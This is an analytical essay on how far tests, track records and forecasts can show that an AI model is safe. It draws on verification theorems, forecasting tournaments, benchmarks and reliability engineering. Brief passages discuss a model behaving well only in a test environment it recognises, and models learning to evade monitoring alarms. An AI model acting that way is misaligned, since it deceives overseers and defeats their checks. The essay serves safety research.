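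Most AI research aims to show what a system can do, and one success may be enough. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that safety research has to provide evidence that hazardous behaviour is absent, including under conditions that were not tested. On this view, the 0.1% of cases in which a system failed are more informative than its benchmark score of 99.9%.

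In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) states the difficulty mathematically. In the paper's simplest example, a system receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. A system with a threshold of 0.04 is therefore aligned, and one with a threshold of 0.06 is not. The two behave differently only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06, so tests outside that range cannot distinguish them, however many are run.

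If a tester runs n tests, at least one gap between them is at least 1/(n + 1) wide. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems falls in the middle of that gap, a tester who must never certify a misaligned system also has to reject some aligned ones, over a range of thresholds at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. This minimum width falls from 0.05 after 9 tests to 0.0005 after 999, but no finite number of tests reduces it to zero.

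Testing can do better than this example suggests. A tester who knows that the boundary is at 0.05 can settle almost every case with a single test at that point. With a language model, nobody knows where the equivalent boundary is, and there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. Current models limit the length of their inputs, so the number of possibilities is finite, but a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10^500 different sequences of just 100 words.

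Agarwal extends the result to other systems by assuming that, for any finite set of tests, there are two possible systems that get the same results even though only one is aligned. This assumption seems reasonable for large neural networks. However, the conclusion follows almost immediately from it, so the theorem mostly makes a familiar worry precise.

A tester who could read the threshold directly from the network's internals would not need any tests. But Agarwal's other theorem is that inspecting a neural network's internals to determine whether it has even a simple property is NP-hard, so no known method can do it in a reasonable time for every large network.

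Agarwal concludes that no procedure can never certify a misaligned system, never reject an aligned one, and also finish in a reasonable time. Any two of these are achievable together. Slow but exact methods are practical for small components such as embedded controllers, and faster methods can give guarantees over a limited range of inputs. Agarwal trained a tiny network to keep its output above a certain level throughout a square region of inputs, then applied a fast method that never certifies wrongly. The method could guarantee the result for up to 49% of the region but was inconclusive for 64% or more.

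Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, stresses that Agarwal's results describe the worst case. They do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. For instance, the laboratory might be able to prove that the small program controlling access to the cluster follows its rules for every possible request, even if it can prove nothing similar about the model making the requests.

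The laboratory also doesn't need a guarantee over all possible inputs because, as Carlsmith notes, a system only has to behave safely on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet. Someone still has to identify those inputs, which Agarwal thinks is harder than the verification itself. The theorems show that no amount of test results would let an advisor certify the new model for every situation. Confidence in the model could still be justified, as confidence in Bob can be without such a certificate.

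### How advice shapes its own record

The laboratory can't determine how accurately its advisor judges interventions just by following its advice. Suppose the advisor reviews 200 requests to give AI systems wider access. It calls 150 of them safe and 50 unsafe, and the laboratory follows its advice each time. Three of the 150 approvals lead to an incident, so 98% of the approvals were right. The laboratory doesn't know how many of the 50 refusals were right, because it never granted the access. The advisor's accuracy over all 200 requests could therefore be anywhere from 73.5% to 98.5%.

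Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. Courts face it when they set bail because they can find out whether a released defendant commits another crime, but not whether a jailed one would have.

The missing scores matter even to a laboratory that worries mainly about catastrophes, and therefore about approvals, which could cause one. The 98% applies only to requests that the advisor was willing to approve. If it refused nearly everything unusual, its record contains almost no evidence about how well it judges unusual requests, and a request for full credentials for a new kind of model would be very unusual.

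The same gap can reward a forecaster for getting things wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts traffic on two roads. Jams are hard to predict on Route A and easy to predict on Route B. If the forecaster announces a terrible jam on Route A, all the drivers take Route B. The forecaster gets a good score for Route B and isn't penalized for the false claim about Route A, because nobody drove there.

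They also give a numerical example, adapted from Othman and Sandholm. A decision-maker can choose between two options, one with a 50% chance of success and one with a 25% chance, and always picks the option with the higher stated chance. The forecaster receives a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. A lower score is better. If the forecaster honestly says 50% and 25%, the decision-maker picks the better option and the expected score is 0.25. If the forecaster instead says 20% and 25%, the decision-maker picks the worse option. The 25% is accurate, the expected score improves to about 0.19, and the false 20% is never tested because the decision-maker didn't choose that option.

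This can happen without the forecaster wanting anything. If developers train an advisor on its scored forecasts, the training could favour calling a model unsafe whenever its behaviour is hard to predict. This would look like sensible caution to the laboratory. It could also lead the laboratory to choose the more dangerous of two plans, if the advisor exaggerates the danger of the safer plan because it is harder to forecast.

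Boeken and colleagues discuss several remedies. One is to reward the forecaster for how well the decision turns out, with a small bonus for accuracy on the option taken. The bonus must be smaller than the difference in value between any two options, so that the forecaster never gains by steering the decision. This gives the forecaster a reason to recommend the best option but does not ensure accurate probabilities for the options nobody takes. Another is to choose every option occasionally and give the rare choices extra weight. If the laboratory overrode one refusal in fifty at random, each of those results would count fifty times. That may be acceptable for minor requests, but the laboratory cannot override a warning of catastrophe at random to see whether it was right.

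### Counterfactuals in simulated worlds

Researchers can rerun a simulated history. Organisations constantly draw lessons from claims about what would have happened, such as the claim that analysts would have avoided a failure if they had double-checked their assumptions. IARPA, the research agency that serves the US intelligence community, started its programme *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* because hardly anyone had studied whether such lessons are usually right.

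Hundreds of people took part. In one of the simulations, computer players played the strategy game Civilization V, and the forecasters received a full report of the game. They then had to judge how things would have turned out if something had been different at, say, turn 100. IARPA barred them from using machine learning or running the alternatives themselves, which left them in a position similar to that of real analysts.

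Tetlock, who worked on IARPA's FOCUS programme, told 80,000 Hours while it was still running that some people who knew the game very well did not forecast accurately, while others who knew little about it did reasonably well using simple statistical rules. Choosing an AI advisor because it is good at research or at writing code is therefore risky, since it may not be good at forecasting in those areas. IARPA reports that FOCUS made analysts better at learning from the past, but its summary includes no accuracy figures, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

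In Conversations with Tyler's *Philip E. Tetlock on Forecasting and Foraging as a Fox* (2020), Tetlock said the next task was to connect skill in simulated worlds with skill in the real one, and suggested an indirect way to do it. Nobody can find out whether NATO and Russia would be on better terms if NATO had not admitted the Baltic states. But people who disagree about that will often also disagree about what Russia will do next under various conditions, and researchers can score some of those forecasts. They can then see which beliefs about the past go with accurate forecasts.

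The laboratory could treat its advisor the same way. If the advisor says last year's model would have misused the credentials because it tended to ignore permission limits, the advisor should also expect other models with that tendency to exceed their permissions in harmless settings. If they don't, the explanation is probably wrong, and the claim about last year's model loses much of its support.

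ForecastBench-Sim tests AI forecasters in a simulated world, using Freeciv, a free game modelled on the Civilization series. A model reads a report on the state of the game at turn 60, with tables covering details such as each civilisation's cities, money and technology. It then answers questions about later turns, and the benchmark continues the game to score the answers. The benchmark has 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 with numerical answers, drawn from 11 worlds. The models made almost no mistakes on questions about the report, so misreading it does not explain their forecasting errors.

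To test claims about interventions, Lee and colleagues copied a saved game, changed one thing and let the copy run on. The change was either switching a civilisation's government to a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury. They asked nine models the same questions with and without the change, and report an average gain for every model on both changes. The gains ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the change of government and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

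In a control with one of the models, Claude Opus 4.5, conditional wording that described no real change barely changed the Brier score (0.165 against 0.169). With the republic, the score rose to 0.360. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was not just reacting to the wording. Higher Brier scores are worse, so the control is evidence that the model responded to the change, but not that it responded well.

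The models were also only modestly accurate overall. Without any intervention, the nine models' average Brier scores (lower is better) on yes-or-no questions ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A forecaster who always said 50% would have scored 0.25. These are 2025 models, and the best current ones may do considerably better.

Across 30 models, scores on the yes-or-no questions had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench, which uses real events. Models that forecast the game well therefore tend to forecast real events well, with many exceptions. The correlation with a general index of AI capability was slightly stronger, at 0.48. More capable models may simply be better at both kinds of forecasting, in which case the 0.43 would be little evidence that any specific skill carries over from one to the other. The 0.43 also comes from ordinary predictions,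 not from the questions about interventions.

Lee and colleagues describe the intervention experiments as demonstrations too small to support firm conclusions, and say the benchmark cannot replace real-world tests. The game is simplified and its computer players follow fixed rules, so skill at predicting them may not carry over to opponents who adapt as people do. This matters for AI safety because one of the main worries is that a model will adapt to the controls around it.

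### Tests close to the dangerous condition

A strategy game differs greatly from a computing cluster. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*, Tetlock said that practising calibrated judgments on one kind of question gives people a real but modest benefit on other kinds. He advised them to practise on questions very similar to the ones they care about. AI systems may transfer skills better or worse than people do, but the advice seems sound for them too, and the laboratory can follow it more closely than anyone who studies wars or elections.

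The laboratory could build a sealed copy of the cluster with false credentials and ask the advisor how often the new model would misuse the credentials under each of 500 conditions. It could run the model a thousand times under each condition and score the advisor's answers. Because nothing in the sealed copy can do damage, the laboratory could also test the conditions that the advisor called unsafe, which would fill the gap left by selective labels. The results would provide direct evidence about the premise that the tested and untested questions draw on the same ability.

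Holding back some conditions that are unlike the rest would be especially useful. If the advisor's estimates are off by 2 percentage points under familiar conditions and by 3 when the model has ten times as much access, its accuracy seems to depend little on familiarity. If they are off by 15 with ten times as much access, the laboratory has little reason to rely on them for a hundred times as much. The transfer premise can therefore be tested for conditions that are merely untried, and a good record can justify a fair amount of trust.

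The sealed copy still differs from the real cluster, because misusing the copy would achieve nothing. A model that recognised the copy might behave well in it for that reason alone. Carlsmith argues that if developers can prevent this kind of pretence, the rest of the problem becomes much easier, because they can study similar changes on safe inputs. The laboratory could, for example, give the model real control of one machine, then ten, then a hundred, and have the advisor predict what would happen at each step. An advisor that got every step right would deserve more trust about the next one, particularly if it could explain the model's behaviour by causes that should still apply at that next step. But the model could not have escaped human control at any of those steps, so its behaviour when it could escape would remain untested.

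## Outcomes that arrive too late

The laboratory cannot check whether its new model and that model's successors will still be under human control in ten years, because people will learn the outcome only around 2036 and the decision is due this month.

Whether a question is checkable can depend on when the decision is due. A laboratory can check a forecast of next year's security incidents if it has time to try the plan for a year before committing to it, but not if it must commit today. Long waits for outcomes also limit an advisor's track record. An advisor that forecasts a month ahead can collect hundreds of scored answers in a year, while one that forecasts ten years ahead has none until the tenth year.

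Slow outcomes are easy to confuse with long tasks. A six-month review of the company's security is a long task, but an expert could start checking it the day the advisor finishes. The advisor might answer the question about human control in ten seconds, and the outcome would still take ten years. Faster computers shorten many long tasks, but not the wait for an outcome that depends on elections, rival companies and models that nobody has built yet.

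### Records that belong to retired models

Someone who made ten-year forecasts in 2016 can show today how they turned out, and is still more or less the same forecaster. AI advisors rarely last that long, because developers tend to replace their best models within a year or so. By the time anyone could score an AI advisor's ten-year forecasts, the model that made them would no longer be in use. To judge a newer model by those forecasts, a laboratory would have to assume that skill carries over from one model to another, as well as from one set of questions to another.

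The laboratory could keep the old model running, but its knowledge would become outdated. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites a benchmark on which language models' performance on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged. Performance still fell, though by less, when the models could look up recent information.

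Developers could also build a long forecasting record in a day by testing a model trained only on text written before 2001, because people already know what happened in the next 25 years. Telling a current model to ignore what it knows is a poor substitute. The same review cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend they did not know the outcomes. However, the model trained on old text would have much less to learn from than the advisor had. If it forecast well, that would be some evidence that models of this kind can forecast decades ahead, and weaker evidence that the advisor can.

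For now, nearly all the evidence about long-range forecasting comes from people.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-range questions. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about risks up to 2100, and tried to change each other's minds. One aim was to find out whether people who forecast the near future well hold different views about the distant future.

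By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual participants did not beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue.

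Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Across three language-model benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Both groups overestimated climate technology, so they weren't simply biased against change. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

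On each of the four AI questions, the experts had given the actual outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters had. If the four results were independent, we could multiply these ratios, and together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four reflect the rapid improvement of language models, so they may be little stronger than a single result as evidence that the experts understood AI better. After three years of waiting, the 38 outcomes may therefore include only one real test of who understood the pace of AI.

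In the tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk. The long-run questions are unresolved, so nobody knows whose beliefs about them are accurate, and the result does not show that skill at short forecasts fails to carry over to long ones. Skill could carry over very well and still have zero correlation with the estimates. For example, if the best estimate of some risk is 3%, skilled forecasters might all say about 3% while unskilled ones are scattered evenly above and below it. A score based on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, which makes any real correlation harder to detect.

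The finding still matters because people hoped the best forecasters could settle the dispute, and their records give no reason to move towards either the higher or the lower estimates of risk. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030 and will show how well people forecast eight years ahead, but most of the century will still be left.

### Forecasts over 25 years

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, a much smaller study by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, covers a longer period. It scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chances of secessions and border changes. By 2022 all the forecasts could be scored.

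The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. Every forecast under the "hindsight rule" is the true frequency of change for the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject and forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons, hindsight rule | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
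| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, hindsight rule | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Expertise improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders. For countries that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years, the specialists had given that outcome an average probability of 72%, compared with 52% for the other forecasters. One explanation Tetlock and colleagues consider is that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while political science has no comparable principles for predicting when borders will move.

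The forecasters' error grew 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Some of that growth has nothing to do with skill, because more countries change over 25 years than over 5 and even the hindsight rule does worse, so it is fairer to compare the forecasters with the rule. On borders, their error was about a third lower than the rule's at 5 and 10 years but only about an eighth lower at 25, so anyone judging them by their first decade would have expected too much. The nuclear specialists matched the rule at 5 years, when only one of the 42 possible changes had happened, but had half its error at 25, so a five-year record would have hidden most of their skill.

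This is real but limited evidence that some people can forecast some things decades ahead. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and they acknowledge that the period was calm. The nuclear results depend on what only three countries did, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Specialists gave lower estimates than the others for the next 10 years (5% against 13%) and the next 25 (11% against 18%). Nobody used one in either period, so the specialists scored better. But the two groups nearly agreed about the next 50 years (29% and 30%) and the next 100 (40% and 42%), so even someone who fully trusted the specialists' record would have learned almost nothing from it about those periods.

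The laboratory's question about human control seems more like a question about borders than one about nuclear weapons. No established theory explains how developers keep or lose control of AI systems over a decade, and the systems are changing far faster than the requirements for building a nuclear weapon.

### Early indicators

If the outcome is too far away, developers can look for an earlier indicator that usually accompanies it. The laboratory might have the advisor predict how often its models will get around monitoring in their first six months, then count the actual cases. Good indicators are hard to find for the largest risks. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe the field as having "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

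Even a convincing indicator can mislead, as cardiologists learned in the 1980s. Among people who had survived a heart attack, those with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them expecting to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial first confirmed that a drug suppressed the extra beats in each patient, then randomly assigned patients to continue with the drug or switch to a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

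The extra beats did predict death, and the drugs did suppress them, but the drugs could also cause fatal disturbances of the heart's rhythm. An advisor with a perfect record of predicting which drugs would suppress the extra beats would have recommended a treatment that more than doubled the death rate.

A count of monitoring alarms could fail in the same way. Models that cause more alarms may well be more dangerous. But if a laboratory trains its models until the alarms stop, it may also teach them to avoid detection, and the models could then be more dangerous despite causing fewer alarms. CAST exposed the mistake within a few years because patients died quickly and the trial had a placebo group. To validate an indicator of control over ten years, developers would need ten years of outcomes from many AI systems.

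### Reciprocal scoring

Other people's forecasts can also substitute for the missing outcome. In reciprocal scoring, which Karger and Tetlock helped develop, each forecaster predicts the median answer of a separate group of skilled forecasters. The organisers can calculate the scores as soon as that group has answered, even if the question is about 2100.

The method assumes that the other group is well informed and trying to be right. If so, a forecaster's best prediction of the group's answer will usually be close to the forecaster's own estimate of the truth. The score therefore rewards careful work and penalises people who exaggerate to make a point.

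Reciprocal scoring also penalises anyone who has noticed something the others have missed. A participant in 2022 might have given AI a 50% chance of a gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025, and correctly guessed that superforecasters would say about 2%. That participant would have done best to answer 2%. The method works better for gathering what skilled people already think than for discovering whether they are all wrong.

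With AI advisors the difficulty is worse. Two copies of one model can predict each other's answers almost perfectly, whatever the truth is.

### Accelerated trials

AI systems work so fast that a short trial can test them on work that would take a person years. Ryan Greenblatt relies on this in the Redwood Research post, where he proposes a trial lasting a fifth of the intended period. If the laboratory wants AI systems to work alone for five months at 50 times human speed, a one-month trial would contain more than four years of work at a human pace. If the systems' reasoning deteriorates or their aims drift after years of work, some of that might show up within the month.

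The trial helps with long tasks but much less with slow outcomes. It would include four years of the systems' work but only one month of everything else, including whatever competitors, governments and attackers do. Redwood Research also warns against including very dangerous tasks, such as training a more powerful AI, unless earlier tests have shown that this is reasonably safe. That could keep the laboratory from observing what it most needs to see, since the question about human control is largely about these more powerful successors.

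Greenblatt expects that checking messy conceptual work won't be much quicker than doing it, so even for long tasks, the laboratory might wait for the reviewers instead of the systems.

### How far ahead AI forecasters have been tested

AI systems now forecast short-range questions about as well as the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The human forecasts date from 2024 and concern different questions, so the institute adjusts for difficulty, and it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated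 their forecasts, which is not how they normally work. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but its criticism seems fair.

Metaculus avoids that problem by giving people and AI systems the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

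Some of the AI systems' accuracy may come from other forecasters. Half of ForecastBench's overall score comes from questions on public forecasting platforms, where a current crowd forecast is available. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that by August 2026 no entrant had clearly beaten the market price it was given, after allowing for the number of entrants tested. The superforecasters had not either. Using a good existing forecast is sensible, but there may not be one for a question about human control of one company's models in 2036.

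ForecastBench asks questions with horizons from a week to ten years. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that most of the questions resolved so far are those with the shortest horizons. The benchmark began in 2024, so no AI system can have a ten-year score yet. The parity has therefore been shown only over weeks and months. There are reasons to expect accuracy to fall over longer horizons, as it did for people in the 25-year study and for AI systems in Lee and colleagues' simulated games.

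A record over months supports a claim about decades only to the extent that the same causes will still be at work. Suppose the advisor's forecasts are very accurate a year ahead, and it puts the chance of losing control of the models in the coming year at 1%. If the risk stays at 1% every year after that, the chance of losing control within ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If the yearly risk instead grows by half each year as the models become more capable, the chance is about 73%. The one-year forecast is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the advisor's one-year record which ten-year figure is right.

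The laboratory can reasonably use such a record to support the 1%. The rest of the ten-year answer is a claim about how the risk will change, and it needs separate support, such as a well-tested theory of what makes AI systems controllable. The nuclear specialists had something like such a theory, and their accuracy lasted. Without one, a good record over months should be given very little weight on a question about decades of AI development, though it is still a reason to prefer this advisor to one that cannot forecast even the next few months.

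The laboratory could also approve the model for one year at a time. Each decision would then need only a one-year forecast, which the laboratory could score before making the next decision. This works only as long as the laboratory can withdraw its approval, and its original question to the advisor was partly about whether it will still be able to do so in the ninth year.

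## Catastrophes too rare to count

If the laboratory approved its new model for one year at a time, it would have a result every year. But when the risk is very small, a year without a catastrophe is almost no evidence of how small it is, because telling one small risk from another takes a great many cases.

### The rule of three

If an event has the same chance p of happening in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This is about 5% when np is 3. So if p were above about 3/n, the event would happen at least once more than 95% of the time. Seeing no events in n trials therefore puts p below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is called the rule of three.

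By this rule, a hundred model-years without a catastrophe put an upper bound of 3% on the yearly risk. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 such model-years, for instance from 30,000 companies that each run a similar model for a year. The trials also have to be independent. If all those companies ran copies of one model with a hidden flaw that only some unusual world event would trigger, their 30,000 years without a catastrophe might provide little more evidence than one year.

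Bayes' rule gives a similar result when we compare two specific risks. A clean record over 300 cases has a 97% chance if the risk is 1 in 10,000 per case and a 5% chance if it is 1 in 100, so the record favours the smaller risk by about 20 to 1. The same record favours a risk of 1 in a million over 1 in 10,000 by only 1.03 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 in that second comparison takes about 30,000 clean cases.

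The same arithmetic limits what an advisor's record on small risks can show. If the advisor gave each of 300 past deployments a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe and none occurred, that is good evidence against an average risk of 1 in 100, but it favours the advisor's figure over 1 in 1,000 by only 1.3 to 1. Brier scores also differ very little between small forecasts when no catastrophe occurs. A forecaster who said 1% every time would have scored 0.0001 and the advisor 0.00000001, so a leaderboard with three decimal places would show both as 0.000, a perfect score.

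### Software and driverless cars

Aviation engineers met this problem when computers began to control aircraft. A common requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that this requirement is reasonable, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

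Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to test such software. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, it fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait more than a million years for a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

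Developers can try to predict a program's reliability by extrapolating from its improvement as they fix faults. Butler and Finelli did this with data from an experiment in which a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as testers removed its first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation standard after testers removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, and the rest get harder and harder to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

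Butler and Finelli found one exception. A system that receives one input a day can be tested in about 16 months if each test takes a tenth of a second. This is encouraging for AI developers, whose models may rarely meet a dangerous situation but can go through simulated ones very quickly. Simulators can also produce many large shocks, as Lee and colleagues note. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The remaining doubts are whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that marks the answers is correct. A million simulated years are of little use if there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out the situation that matters.

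In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock applied the formula behind the rule of three to driverless cars. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. If the death rate was about the same as for human drivers, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

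The robotaxi company Waymo has now driven almost as far as the first of those distances. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), the company counts 841 fewer injury-causing crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had. That is strong evidence about injuries, but those miles would meet RAND's standard for deaths only if nobody had died in them, and an injury count doesn't show whether anyone did.

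Waymo could collect this evidence because the public let it carry passengers before the evidence existed. A fatal crash kills a few people at a time, so regulators can let a fleet grow and stop it if the results are bad. A laboratory cannot learn this way about a catastrophe it could not reverse.

### What prior evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and a sensible estimate should use that knowledge. Littlewood and Strigini therefore use Bayes' rule. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a program that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t hours without a failure. A stronger prior belief leads to a stronger conclusion. But Littlewood and Strigini find that, to conclude from a 1,000-hour test that the program has an even chance of running for a million more, the observer essentially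 has to believe in the million hours before the test begins. Nearly all the confidence comes from the prior belief, so that belief needs good support of its own.

A

 method's perfect record gives a developer only limited assurance that it will work next time. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and we started with no opinion about its reliability, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is 95% after 18 successes and 99% after 98, but even a 1% chance of failure is far higher than one in a billion.

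Littlewood and Strigini's later article gives more weight to a different kind of prior, the probability that a program is perfect. Engineers might be 99% sure that the small program controlling access to the cluster has no faults, and then see it run for a year without failing. If it is faulty and has a chance s of surviving any given year, the chance that it survives the first year and fails in the second is s(1 − s), which is at most 1 in 4. Since the chance that it is faulty is only 1 in 100, the chance of a failure in the second year is at most about 1 in 400, whereas someone who started with no opinion would have said 1 in 2.

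This large gain is available for programs simple enough that people can hope to get them completely right, but nobody has grounds for being 99% sure that a large neural network never makes a mistake. Bridge builders can also gain confidence by loading a structure well beyond anything it will meet in use. AI developers lack this source of confidence, because software tends to fail on particular combinations of inputs, and there may be no single kind of stress to increase. Even a formal proof leaves some doubt, because it may contain an error, and a flawed proof provides no evidence about how often the program fails.

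In response to these limits, British nuclear regulators ruled that a plant's designers could not assume safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence. Designers who needed a lower figure for the plant had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. Littlewood and Strigini do not think one number can suit every system, which seems right, since a few lines of code and an air traffic control network are hardly comparable. But the rule rests on a sound principle, that the strength of the evidence should limit how small a risk anyone may claim.

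### The chance that the argument is wrong

With too few cases to count, experts usually estimate a tiny risk by argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that such an argument gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

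A report might put the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw.

Serious flaws are probably not much rarer than this. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Physics has examples too. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

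A central part of the safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York estimated a chance of less than 2 in a billion per year that the machine would create a form of matter that destroys the Earth. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument. It relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies under natural particle collisions. But all observers find that their own planet has survived, however common such disasters are, because nobody is left on the destroyed planets. The same problem affects any record of years without human extinction. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected argument still gave a very low risk, below one in a trillion per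 year.

The laboratory can apply the formula to its advisor. Say the advisor erred in 1 of 200 scored safety arguments, and now argues that the new model's yearly risk is 1 in a million. Suppose also that when the advisor errs, the true risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is

0.995 × 0.000001 + 0.005 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000051,

or about 1 in 20,000. Had the advisor said 1 in a trillion, the result would still have been about 1 in 20,000. Its track record thus sets a floor under the risk that the laboratory may believe, and no argument from this advisor alone can take the figure much lower.

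The advisor that judged 980 of 1,000 arguments correctly had an error rate of 2%, which raises the floor to about 1 in 5,000. The laboratory therefore could not accept that advisor's word that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, however careful the argument looked. To lower the floor to 1 in a million, an advisor would need an error rate of 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, demonstrating that error rate would take about 30,000 scored arguments without a mistake. This assumes that the advisor errs no more often on the real argument than on the scored ones.

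The 1 in 100 is the weakest number in the calculation, and Ord and colleagues agree that this term is the hardest to estimate. If a failed argument left a risk of only 1 in 10,000, the overall risk would be about 1 in 670,000, and the advisor's stated figure would be nearly right. For particle colliders, a physicist could reasonably put the term very low, because most speculative ways of destroying the Earth are wrong whether or not anyone has a good argument against them. A very low estimate is harder to justify for a capable AI model with full credentials, because there is a fairly clear route from misuse to serious harm.

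When the stated risk is one in a billion, extra uncertainty is more likely to raise it than lower it, because almost any alternative is higher. Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning wouldn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. With no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the method to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and that readers should take reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk would rise to about one in ten million.

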